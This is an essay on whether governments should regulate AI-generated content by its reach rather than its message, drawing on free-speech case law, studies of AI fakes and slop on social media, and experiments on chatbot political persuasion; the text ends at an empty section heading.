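# Regulating AI-generated content by its reach instead of by what it says

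## What a reach rule is, and the argument for it

Governments that want to reduce the harm from AI-generated text, images and video can restrict what the content says or shows, or they can attach conditions to how many people it reaches and how it spreads. Either kind of law could apply to an example from *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026), in which a TikTok user posts a realistic AI fake of Donald Trump kowtowing to Xi Jinping to suggest that the American president secretly serves Chinese interests. One country might ban realistic AI videos of politicians doing things they never did. Another might have no such ban but require platforms to stop recommending any video for 24 hours once a million people have seen it.

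In the first country the video is illegal from the moment of upload, however many people watch it. Somebody has to judge whether it looks real, whether the event ever happened, and whether a viewer would take it for satire. In the neighbouring country the platform pauses the video when it reaches a million viewers, as it would pause a clip of a football goal, and no official needs to watch either. The ban is a content rule, which applies because of what a message says or shows. The pause is a reach rule, which applies because of how many people something reaches, through which channel, or how it spreads.

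Interest in reach rules comes largely from concern about the lawful speech that content rules remove, delay, hide or deter. Brown points out that the kowtow video communicates a political message whether or not it is true, so a policy of removing such videos frustrates a user's interest in speaking. Records of removals also don't include the chilling effect, which is the speech people withhold for fear of a rule. For example, a satirist who cannot predict how a regulator will read her joke may not post it.

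Some bills mix the two approaches. The Health Misinformation Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2021, would have exposed platforms to liability for health misinformation if an algorithm that was not "neutral" promoted it. The Secretary of Health and Human Services would have defined the misinformation, as the R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* notes. The bill was a content rule because liability depended on an official's view of whether a post was false, as well as on how the post spread.

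### Four ways to count an audience

The word "reach" entered the debate from print and television advertising (Reisman, 2023, *From Freedom of Speech and Reach to Freedom of Expression and Impression*). It can refer to at least four quantities, and a law has to specify one.

The item audience is the number of people who see one post, video or article, which is what the million-viewer law counts. The speaker audience is the number of people who follow or regularly read one speaker. Speaker audiences are very unequal. *Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026), a companion paper, cites measurements by Zhu and Lerman on Twitter (now X), where the top 20 percent of users had more than 96 percent of all followers and drew 93 percent of retweets.

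The channel audience is the number of people to whom a broadcaster, cable operator or platform can deliver content. Speakers with few followers can pay to reach some of these people. The legal scholar Miller (2021), in *Amplified Speech*, put the price at about a dollar a click on Facebook and over $400,000 for thirty seconds during a popular television show. A channel's owner can reach them without paying. According to reporting that Brown cites, Elon Musk ordered X's engineers in 2023 to change the recommendation algorithm so that it pushed his posts to everyone on the platform. Last, the user base is the number of people who use an AI system, whatever it says to each of them.

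On social media these numbers tend to move together, since speakers with many followers usually get many views. But if a chatbot has 100 million users and each reads only the answers to their own questions, every answer has just one viewer, and each user is, in Brown's phrase, "an audience of one". A law that applies at a million viewers per item would never apply to this chatbot, however many people relied on it.

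The chatbot has a speaker audience only if it is a speaker, and scholars disagree about whether it is. Tim Wu argued in 2013 that speaking machines are communication tools without speech rights of their own. Massaro and Norton argued in 2016 that AI systems may become independent enough for the speech to count as theirs. Brown, who reviews the dispute, also doubts that language models have any interests for such a right to protect. The chatbot's speaker audience is zero on Wu's view, but if the chatbot is a speaker, its audience is 100 million regular readers, more than almost any human being has.

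A regulator would want to know how many people received the same claim, and neither the user base nor the item audience measures that. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's 100 million users ask about the same election candidate in one week, and the chatbot repeats the same false claim to all of them. Two million people have then read the claim. The item audience is still one, because each person read it in a separate conversation, while the user base is 100 million, most of whom asked about something else. Once a user copies an answer or a generated video onto TikTok, the item audience starts to grow in the ordinary way, but TikTok has the count and the AI company does not.

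### Trigger and duty

Every rule of this kind has a trigger, which determines whom it applies to, and a duty, which is what it requires. Both concern reach in the million-viewer law, which requires a platform to limit a video's spread once it has a million viewers. Other laws use audience size only in the trigger or only in the duty.

| | The duty limits reach | The duty is something else |
|---|---|---|
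| **The message is the trigger** | Platforms must demote false health claims | Nobody may publish the kowtow video; publishers must label it |
| **Audience size is the trigger** | Platforms must pause any video after a million viewers | Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services |

Demotion means showing content to fewer people without removing it. Facebook once demoted posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false, which cut their viewership by 80 percent on average, according to *Amplification and Its Discontents*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by a former associate general counsel at Google. A law that ordered such demotions would limit reach, but it would still be a content rule, because a fact-checker or an official must first decide which posts are false. European law has had something close to this since 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice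 held in *Google Spain* that search engines must, on request, drop certain personal information from the results for certain queries, even where the website may lawfully go on publishing it. Google has still had to judge content under that ruling, assessing some 4 million web pages and weighing matters such as how many years must pass before a convicted drunk driver may hide the conviction from a search.

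A cap on reach, which stops an item, a speaker or a channel from going further, also differs from a duty that lets them grow but requires more of them once their reach is large. The EU's Digital Services Act mostly imposes duties of this kind, reserving its heaviest obligations for services above a set number of users, so ChatGPT's status under the Act depends on its user count. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) nonetheless treats the Act as a step towards governing amplification itself.

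The two designs put lawful speech at risk differently. A cap reduces the audience for particular items, and anyone with the platform's data can measure the loss. A duty on large services restricts speech only through what those services do to comply. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court warned that a bookseller who is strictly liable for obscene books will stock fewer books of every kind. A platform with a legal duty to reduce risk can likewise restrict lawful content, and if it does so by quiet demotion, users may never notice.

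Reach rules can also increase a post's audience. Brown proposes "recommendation floors", under which a platform would guarantee each verified account a minimum number of showings for a limited number of political posts a week. The floor would apply regardless of the opinion a post expresses, but somebody would still have to decide which posts are political.

### How courts test such laws

American courts first classify a law that burdens speech as content-based, meaning that it depends on the message, or content-neutral. This classification generally determines which test they apply, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*, a law firm's digest. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Most content-based laws fail this test. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny,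 which requires that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. If the law regulates the time, place or manner of speaking, it must also leave the speaker ample alternative channels.

This difference decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in the Supreme Court in January 2025. Congress had required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the platform or lose access to the American market. The government said it wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. The Court found that this reason neither referred to the content on TikTok nor reflected disagreement with any message, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

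Part of the Supreme Court's reasoning about TikTok matters for reach rules, which single out big speakers by design. Laws that favour some speakers over others draw strict scrutiny when favouring them reflects a preference about content, but not when a special characteristic of the speaker justifies the different treatment. The Court found that TikTok's foreign control and the scale of its data collection justified treating it differently. The justices added that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a "distinct inquiry", as SCOTUSblog reported, so the decision does not establish that size alone is enough.

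European courts judge restrictions on speech without first sorting them into two classes. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as public safety or the reputation of others, and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights takes "necessary" to mean that the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to it. EU courts apply a similar proportionality test, asking whether the measure suits its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive.

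Under such a test, a government can use audience size directly as an argument for regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sketches the argument that wide circulation makes the harm worse, which strengthens the state's interest, and that removing a post from recommendations restricts speech less than deleting it. Its author thinks American doctrine has little room for such balancing.

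### From a slogan to an argument

People often sum up the case for reach rules with the slogan "free speech is not free reach." It goes back to Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda and rumours and published "Free Speech Is Not the Same As Free Reach" in *Wired* in 2018. *Writing*, the list of essays on her website, describes the article's subject as bad-faith politicking about search algorithms, which makes it harder for technology companies to solve the real problems. The Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithmic Megaphones and Free Speech* (2018) introduced a second article, about Facebook's removal of accounts, with the question of whether a right to speech equals a right to reach millions of people.

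DiResta was writing about companies. On a podcast from FIRE, an American free speech organisation, transcribed as *Debating social media content moderation*, she lists three things a platform can do with a post it dislikes: remove it, reduce its circulation, or add a label to inform readers. She has argued for years that removal backfires by turning the post into forbidden knowledge. X later adopted a version of her phrase, "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", as its policy. The company credits the policy with reducing hate speech, while researchers point to studies in which hate speech rose. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform* suggests that both may be right.

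A company that hosts a post owes it no promotion. A legislature is in another position, because constitutional free speech rights bind governments. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes DiResta's line with approval and then adds: "With narrow exceptions, the government can't restrict speech or reach." To get from the slogan to a law, its supporters need an argument with four premises:

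1. Harm grows with reach.
2. Limiting reach restricts speech less than banning it.
3. Reach can be counted and limited without judging the message.
4. Such rules therefore cost less lawful expression.

The claim that harm grows with reach is easiest to accept for election falsehoods, where a wider audience means more misled voters. Miller adds that reach also affects competition among speakers, because mass media slots are scarce, and whoever fills them crowds out others and has little need to answer opponents with smaller audiences. Other harms depend little on audience size. A sexual deepfake can wreck a victim's life even if only her family and employer see it, and instructions for a weapon need only one capable reader to cause harm.

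It is also unsettled how much social media exposure changes people. The R Street Institute, which opposes most regulation of ranking, points to an experiment in which people who stayed off social media before the 2020 American election showed no strong overall change in polarization. That experiment tested whole platforms and broad attitudes, so it provides little evidence about the effect of one convincing fake. A better study would compare the damage from the same item, or the same kind of item, at different audience sizes.

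Why speakers need an audience determines whether limiting the reach of speech is a lighter restriction than banning it. Miller gives the fullest defence of the premise that it is. On her account, an audience supports autonomy, because people work out their beliefs and identity partly by having others recognise and affirm them. Varied, responsive, familiar or supportive listeners help with this, but beyond some size, extra listeners add little of these qualities and may dilute them. An audience also lets citizens take part in self-government, but this could justify a right to at most an equal share of attention, since "we cannot all be heard by millions". Very large audiences therefore deserve protection mainly for what the public gains from them, and Miller would let the state limit mass speech where it narrows the range of views that voters hear. She puts mass amplification, very roughly,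 at a few million people in the United States, so the imaginary pause at one million would begin below her threshold.

Brown accepts this for self-respect but denies it for politics, where influence is relative. A citizen with a loyal audience of five hundred is still not the equal of an opponent who speaks to five million. This objection counts against limiting small speakers, but it could just as well justify limiting the opponent. Brown makes a stronger argument in his chapter on AI. He argues that a platform that hides a post from everyone who does not search for it frustrates the speaker about as much as one that deletes it, so demotion needs a justification just as removal does. The second Justice Harlan had a similar concern in a 1968 Supreme Court case on draft-card burning. According to *Respecting Listeners’ Autonomy*, he would not have upheld even an incidental restriction that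 entirely kept a speaker from "reaching a significant audience".

Miller and Brown disagree less than they seem to, because they have different limits in mind. A speaker whose content is paused after a million viewers has already reached a million people, but one whose content is demoted from the first minute may reach nobody. The premise holds for high limits and weakens as the limit drops.

In American law, however, courts do not apply a more lenient test just because a restriction is milder. When the Supreme Court struck down limits on sexually explicit cable channels in *United States v. Playboy* (2000), it wrote that the distinction between burdening and banning speech "is but a matter of degree", and that content-based burdens must pass the same scrutiny as content-based bans. An order to demote false health claims therefore gets strict scrutiny, even if the demotion is slight. The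 TikTok law got intermediate scrutiny, although it could have closed a platform with 170 million American users.

The legal argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that governments can count and limit reach without judging the message. Platforms can count views fairly easily. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a circuit breaker, a rule that slows or pauses the spread of any item once it passes a numerical limit, such as a total number of displays or an hourly rate of growth. Like a limit on loudspeaker volume, the rule applies regardless of what is said. Rules on amplification, meaning the exposure that a distributor adds beyond hosting or transmitting content, are harder to write because the baseline for measuring that added exposure is disputed, including in Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court*.

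Generative AI makes it harder even to count viewers. Someone who produces a hundred different versions of the kowtow video, each with 20,000 viewers, has reached up to two million people without triggering the million-viewer law. Software can match near-identical copies, but a person or a program has to interpret two quite different fakes to decide whether they contain the same accusation, and the rule then depends on content.

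Even if a reach rule is neutral towards users, platforms can still bring their own free-speech claims. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on content moderation, Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their standards to decide what a feed shows and in what order. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) applies this to AI-generated misinformation and concludes that courts will probably treat a platform's decision to promote or demote it as protected editorial judgment. A circuit breaker overrides that judgment for every popular item. Challengers could also argue that the neutral wording is a pretext, especially where legislators have said which content they hope to slow.

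The last premise, that reach rules do less harm to lawful expression, is a conclusion, and it does not follow from the others without a further fact. A reach rule may restrict each item only slightly and still do more harm in total, because it applies to many lawful items that a content rule would leave alone. Content rules harm lawful expression mainly through mistakes. The R Street Institute calculates that a platform with 350 million uploads a day would make hundreds of thousands of moderation errors daily even at 99.9 percent accuracy. Reach rules lead to few mistakes of that kind, but they restrict lawful speech even when they work as designed.

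Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform enforcing a content rule makes 350,000 errors a day, and that half of them are removals of lawful posts that would each have had 1,000 viewers. Those removals lose 175 million viewings. Suppose also that one upload in 100,000, or 3,500 a day, passes a million viewers, that nearly all of these are lawful, and that the reach rule's pause loses each of them half a million viewings. The pauses lose 1.75 billion viewings in total. The reach rule affects a fiftieth as many posts and removes none, but it loses ten times as many viewings. Which rule harms expression less depends on whether the harm is measured by speakers silenced or by viewings lost.

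According to Miller, views after the first million matter little to the speaker, so the question becomes what the public missed. The public loses almost nothing if a clip of a football goal is delayed by a day. But news can also become popular suddenly. The hard case in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the videos of the deaths of Philando Castile and George Floyd, two Black men whom police officers killed in Minnesota in 2016 and 2020. A limit on sudden spikes would slow this kind of material.

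## Does harm from AI-generated content grow with its audience?

Pausing the spread of content once it reaches a million viewers delays football clips and videos of police violence along with the fakes. The pause cannot undo harm from the first million viewings, so the delay is justified only if the fakes would have done more harm by spreading further. The case for a pause therefore depends on how the harm from one item changes as more people see it.

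### Political deception

In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), from the University of Westminster and the fact-checking charity Full Fact, compared the audiences of fakes with their potential for harm. They collected 112 fact checks that Full Fact had published between January 2025 and March 2026 and that raised the possibility of AI involvement. The fact-checkers were certain that AI had played a part in 33 cases and almost certain in 13. In the rest, they were less sure or did not assess the likelihood.

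The researchers then asked the same questions about each item, in a fixed order. Was it substantively false, or wrong only in a detail that left viewers with the right idea? Could acting on it lead to a real consequence, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health? Did enough people believe it for that to happen, and did they have the means and motive to act? An item had "substantive potential" for harm if it met every criterion and earlier research had linked similar claims to similar effects. The label describes a risk, and the team did not try to prove that any item had caused harm.

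Forty-six items passed and 66 failed. Of the failures, 17 were wrong only in a detail, 19 were about something inconsequential, 24 were believed by too few people, and 6 were believed by people who could not or would not act.

Twenty-two of the 112 items had at least a million views. The most viewed, an AI-generated picture of a political protest in Turkey, had more than 11 million on X. A retired American general's post of an AI-altered image of security forces shooting a protester in Minneapolis had more than 9 million. Yet more than half of the 22 had little or no potential for consequences. A fake photograph of Nicolás Maduro in American custody gave viewers a correct idea of what had happened to him. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage drew 1.8 million views, but the replies were overwhelmingly sceptical. A fake image showed the Burj Khalifa on fire, but people in Dubai knew it wasn't,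 and people elsewhere who believed the image had few ways to act on it.

Some small audiences mattered more than larger ones. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, but it came up at Prime Minister's Questions. An AI image of policemen kneeling before a group of Muslims, which the team thought could reduce trust in the police, had almost 160,000 views. An example that doesn't involve AI is the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. Very few South Africans had heard of it in 2000, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy because of it, with disastrous results.

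These counts give a rough idea of how much potentially harmful content the million-viewer law would miss. If more than half of the 22 most-viewed items lacked potential for harm, at most ten had it. At least 36 of the 46 potentially harmful items therefore had fewer than a million recorded views, so the law would not have applied to them. The true number may be somewhat lower, because platforms restrict researchers' access to audience data and nobody can count views on encrypted services.

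The sample probably makes the link between audience and harm look weaker than it is. Full Fact checks claims that have spread widely or could hurt people, so a trivial fake enters the sample if it has 5 million views but not if it has 300. Among all fakes in circulation, the popular ones may well be more dangerous on average. This selection has less effect on the results for fakes above a given view limit. If a regulator had stepped in at a million views, more than half of its interventions would have been against fakes with little potential to hurt anyone, even without counting the accurate and harmless videos that also pass a million.

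### How far AI fakes spread

Reach rules would matter more for AI content if it travelled further than other content. Most of the evidence comes from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note once raters with differing views agree that it is helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) analysed 82,076 posts that had received helpful notes between January 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 6,024 (about 7 percent) contained AI-generated content. X showed them 40 percent more often on average than the other misleading posts. Adjusting for topic, media type, follower count and other differences reduced the gap to 12 percent.

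The same AI posts looked less dangerous than the others. The researchers had a language model rate every post for believability and harmfulness, and human coders checked a sample of the ratings. The model rated 77 percent of the AI posts hard to believe, against 62 percent of the others, and put more of the AI posts in the lowest category of harmfulness. Across the whole dataset, which consisted of posts that users had already flagged as misleading, posts of medium or high believability received fewer likes and views than implausible ones. More harmful posts also received fewer views, though users reposted them more.

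*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) extended the record to January 2026 with about 150,000 pairs of notes and posts containing images or video. It counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top one percent for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as in the whole sample, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. Real pictures with false captions were slightly under-represented among viral posts, but they made up 60 percent of the image posts and 76 percent of the video posts. A reach rule that applied only to AI content would therefore not cover most visual misinformation on X. It would also depend on recognising AI content, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that detection tools became less accurate as image generators improved.

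In the same study, the median AI video had been online for 11.3 hours when it received its first note, about two hours longer than the median real video with a false caption. Slowing fast-growing posts during those hours would give checkers time to catch up, but it would slow accurate posts too.

*Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Grinberg et al., 2019) found that 1 percent of the American voters it tracked accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources, and that 0.1 percent did nearly 80 percent of the sharing. If a few accounts do most of the spreading, a regulator can watch only those accounts. AI-generated misinformation seems less concentrated. Drolsbach and colleagues found that the accounts posting it were younger, had about a third fewer followers on average, and had each posted fewer flagged items (1.44, against 2.43 for other misinformation).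 A rule aimed at prolific or very large accounts would therefore miss more of it. Large accounts still matter when they share a fake, as Elon Musk did with an AI image of masked men carrying axes in a Birmingham hospital, which had more than 1.7 million views.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Fraud can cause losses even with a small audience, and the losses grow with each victim. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that individuals in Britain lose nearly £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams, only some of which involve AI. One item in their sample was a fake news article claiming that Martin Lewis, a well-known personal finance adviser, had been arrested for promoting a cryptocurrency platform. The article encouraged readers to use the platform, and some replied that they intended to.

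Suppose, with invented numbers, that one viewer in 10,000 falls for such an advert and loses £5,000. An advert with a million viewers produces 100 victims and £500,000 in losses. Fifty versions with 20,000 viewers each produce the same total. The million-viewer law would ignore all fifty versions, and it would pause the single advert only after all 100 victims had paid. Generative AI makes the fifty versions cheap to produce. It also lets a criminal imitate the voice of a victim's friend or relative in a call made only to that victim.

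The harm from sexual deepfakes depends even less on audience size, because much of it comes from who sees the image and from the fact that it exists. The British sample contained no sexual deepfakes, probably because fact-checkers look for claims of public interest, so its findings on audience size do not apply to them. To protect a teenager whose classmates pass around a fake nude, a limit would have to apply after a few dozen viewers, which would stop much of what people post. Labels do not help much either, since the image humiliates her even when everyone knows it is fake.

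Lawmakers have been moving towards rules for such specific harms. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, coded 409 laws, policies and proposals on harmful online information from 1995 to 2025. Earlier measures relied heavily on broad bans on "false information", while recent ones more often target deepfakes, non-consensual intimate images, election interference or risks to children. Non-consensual intimate images are easier to define than falsehood in general, because a court need not decide what is true in politics.

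### Low-quality content and the flooding argument

People now use "slop" to mean careless AI-generated content made in bulk for views. A single slop video seldom misleads anyone about anything important, so any harm must come from the quantity.

Platforms show a lot of AI-generated video, though the measurements are rough. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. It counted 104 AI-generated videos, or 21 percent, in data from October 2025. It repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026 for *The TikTok AI Slop Report* and counted 294 out of 500, or 59 percent. Each test used one account, Kapwing's own staff decided what to count, and the TikTok count included compilation videos with AI-written scripts and voiceovers. The tests also cover only what a platform recommends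 before it knows anything about the user. The staff separately looked at 2,000 videos featured under popular children's tags on TikTok and classed 57 percent as slop.

Some slop reaches a mass audience, and a limit on each item's audience would catch it. Kapwing found that an Indian channel, Bandar Apna Dost, had 2.07 billion views on just over 500 videos, or about 4 million per video. Most of them showed a realistic AI monkey in human situations. Kapwing estimated the channel's advertising income at roughly $4.25 million a year. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), the major platforms fuel slop by paying popular creators while building their own AI video tools, so a cap on views would reduce the makers' main reward.

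YouTube has instead tried to judge which channels are slop. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that the platform terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, and that human creators who never show their faces on camera complain that the crackdown penalises them too. A numerical cap on reach would avoid that judgment, but it would also limit the most popular human creators.

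The more serious worry about volume concerns politics, and it predates generative AI. Wu (2018) argues in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* that American free speech law developed when speech was scarce and the main danger was a government that jailed dissidents. There are now so many speakers that listeners' attention is scarce instead. Someone can silence a critic without stopping them from speaking, by paying fake commentators or running bots until hardly anyone notices what the critic says, a tactic Wu calls "flooding". China's government is the best-known example. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that it fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year, mainly to distract the public from contentious subjects.

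A flood of content can do harm even if no single item is false or widely read. A per-item limit would never apply to the flood, and it could make the imbalance worse. Suppose a campaign posts a thousand videos that get 20,000 viewers each, while one popular rebuttal is on its way to 5 million. A law that pauses items at a million viewers would pause the rebuttal, while the campaign would get its 20 million views without interruption.

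Repetition also affects people who see several of the items. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more likely to believe a claim the more often they encountered it. Thirty of their 112 items claimed that the British authorities were either bringing in new fines and charges or restricting personal freedoms. The videos of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing such measures followed a nearly identical template, so the team suspected an organised operation or at least copying. If one viewer sees ten of these videos, a counter that tracks each video separately won't show that the same person received the same message ten times.

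It is less certain how much damage floods of AI-generated content do. Most of what Kapwing counted was entertainment, which may displace other entertainment rather than political news. A large number of uploads also doesn't crowd out other speakers by itself, because a ranking algorithm decides which uploads people see. The British researchers could not measure whether the Starmer videos had changed anyone's attitudes. Wu looks mainly to law enforcement against fraud, harassment and the impersonation of humans, which targets the deceiver's conduct and applies however many people each message reaches. A reach rule could address the problem more directly by counting the combined audience of an account or a network, but someone would first have to work out which accounts belong together.

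### Persuasion in private conversation

Chatbot conversations are the clearest case of influence that doesn't depend on how many people see each item, because each conversation usually has an audience of one. Two large sets of randomized experiments from 2025 measured this influence. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that researchers had measured for video advertisements in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

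*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Conversations changed minds 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, mostly because the trained model made more factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

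These experiments measured what a chatbot can do when it is instructed to persuade and participants have agreed to talk to it. A campaign outside the laboratory has to get voters to start the conversation and stay in it, which is difficult and expensive. A company whose assistant people already consult every day does not have that problem. The number of users also affects the possible harm, because a slanted answer matters more from an assistant with 100 million users than from one with 10,000. But that number measures only the capacity for harm, since it is the same whether the answers are slanted or fair.

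A single AI answer can also matter, depending on who reads it. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police apologised after an AI error had helped justify a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Only two of the 112 items in the British sample were chatbot text, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues name this as an area for further research.

### What a limit on reach could catch

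The million-viewer law would affect these harms very differently.

| Harm | What makes it worse | Effect of a pause at a million viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Political falsehoods | More believers, or one powerful believer | Slows the few largest, after the first million viewings |
| Fraud | Each additional victim | Stops a single mass advert late; misses the same advert in many versions |
| Sexual deepfakes | Who sees the image, as well as how many | May slow fakes of celebrities; does nothing for most victims |
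| Slop | Total volume | Catches hit videos, including harmless ones; misses bulk uploads |
| Flooding | Total volume and repetition | Misses it, and may slow popular replies |
| Chatbot persuasion | Number of conversations | Never applies |

The best case for a limit on reach is a rumour that could set off violence. A crowd has to gather while people still believe the rumour, and a day's delay gives the police and reporters time to answer it. A very large audience is also more likely to include someone dangerous. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the example of "Pizzagate", a false story about a child sex ring in a Washington restaurant. Hundreds of thousands of Americans believed it, and one of them went there with a gun.

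If each viewer independently has a chance *p* of acting violently, the chance that at least one of *n* viewers does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of an attack is over 99 percent with 5 million viewers, 63 percent if the rumour is stopped at a million, and about 10 percent if it is stopped at 100,000. These figures depend on the invented value of *p*, but for any very rare reaction, a limit prevents most of the danger only if it applies well before the audience is large enough to make an attack likely. A limit at 100,000 viewers would also pause many more lawful items than a limit at a million, and it is far below the few million viewers at which Miller's case for limiting mass speech begins.

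## When a limit on reach is a limit on speech

A limit low enough to stop a dangerous rumour early would also pause many lawful posts, so it matters how much a pause restricts their authors' speech. Supporters of reach rules argue that the restriction is small, because the post stays online, its author may repeat it, and the law stops only its further spread.

### Why an audience might not be part of speech

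Few people dispute that freedom of speech gives nobody a right to be listened to. The conservative commentator Dennis Prager sued YouTube for demonetizing and otherwise disfavouring his videos. A federal appeals court rejected his claim because YouTube is not part of the government, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts. On this view, a law that ends recommendations takes away only a benefit, because speakers were never entitled to be recommended.

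The Supreme Court took a similar approach to sound trucks (vans with loudspeakers) in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949). According to an extract published by the University of Virginia, the opinion upholding a city's limits on the trucks accepted that they reached more people more easily and cheaply, but held that this alone did not justify constitutional protection while other "easy means of publicity" were open.

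However, this argument confuses a right to an audience with the right to speak to willing listeners without government interference. A right to an audience would be a claim on other people, who would have to print an article or watch a video. Free speech law protects only the narrower right. A novelist cannot make a publisher accept her book, but a law against printing more than 10,000 copies of any novel would still restrict her, her publisher and the readers who couldn't get a copy. Prager would likewise have had a much better case against a statute that limited the reach of its videos.

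In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected another attempt to separate speech from its distribution. Vermont had stopped pharmacies from selling records of what each doctor prescribed, which drug companies used to target their sales pitches. Some doctors found the targeted pitches useful, while others thought the practice invaded their privacy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011), which advises Congress. A federal appeals court had treated a similar New Hampshire law mainly as a regulation of conduct. Six justices struck down Vermont's law, and Justice Kennedy wrote that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech", according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia.

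*Sorrell* does not settle whether a neutral limit on reach is lawful. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* describes the Vermont law as a burden based on both content and speaker, since it depended on who wanted the records and for what purpose. A pause that applies to every video at a million viewers depends on neither content nor speaker. After *Sorrell*, though, a government cannot defend the pause by saying that distribution isn't speech.

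### Burdens and bans

Cable companies scrambled sexually explicit channels so that only subscribers could watch them, but cheap scrambling let some pictures and sound through, and children might come across them. Congress tried to address this in 1996 with Section 505 of the Telecommunications Act, which required the companies either to block such channels completely or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most chose the restricted hours (69 percent in one survey).

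As a result, the channels were unavailable for two-thirds of the day, even in homes that paid for them and had no children. Households had watched 30 to 50 percent of their adult programming before 10 p.m., so Playboy lost a large part of its audience even though Congress had not banned any programmes.

In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), five of the nine justices found Section 505 unconstitutional, and the decision made burdens on speech face the same test as bans. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the law was content-based because it covered only channels devoted mainly to sexual programming. It did not apply to HBO, even if HBO's signal leaked in the same way.

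How mild a restriction is still matters under strict scrutiny, because the government must use the least restrictive means that works. Another section of the same Act let any household ask its cable company to block a channel completely for free. Fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers had asked. The government took this as proof that voluntary blocking failed. The Court thought it equally possible that few people knew about the offer or that few were bothered by the leaks, and the government lost because it had the burden of proof.

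A law that limits the reach of some kind of content can be easier to defend because it is milder than a ban, but a court can still strike it down if an even milder measure would work. For AI-generated video, the nearest equivalent to household blocking is a setting that lets each user switch such videos off. Under strict scrutiny, a government defending a compulsory limit on these videos would have to prove that this setting would not achieve the law's goal.

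In her Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Daphne Keller applies *Playboy* to laws that would make platforms demote certain posts. Such a law would regulate companies but burden their users' speech, just as section 505 regulated cable operators but burdened programme makers. Playboy won by asserting its own rights, not the operators', so users could sue over a demotion law even if the platforms were willing to comply.

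Keller finds that courts have reasoned similarly about other partial restrictions. The Supreme Court did not let Cincinnati keep advertising flyers out of well-placed newsracks while allowing newspapers there. An appeals court stopped the Federal Election Commission from restricting more speech in a web page's title than in its text, since the text is useless if nobody reaches the page. In *Packingham v. North Carolina*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, and rejected the argument that they could speak on other websites. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, so its reasoning can also apply to laws that courts treat as content-neutral.

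She then poses a dilemma for anyone who wants platforms to demote illegal posts. If platforms can reliably recognise illegal speech, the law should make them delete it. If they cannot, a duty to demote will hide some lawful speech by mistake, just as a duty to delete would remove some. She writes that exclusion from the feed would amount to "banishment" for people on platforms where most viewing happens in ranked feeds.

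The dilemma is less convincing when time is short. A platform may suspect a video is fake for several hours before anyone can check it. Slowing the video during those hours limits its spread in case it is fake and keeps it available in case it is real. Keller herself notes that platforms may want to reduce a post's visibility while it waits for a moderator. But a company can do this voluntarily, without a statute that would face strict scrutiny.

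### Limits on quantity

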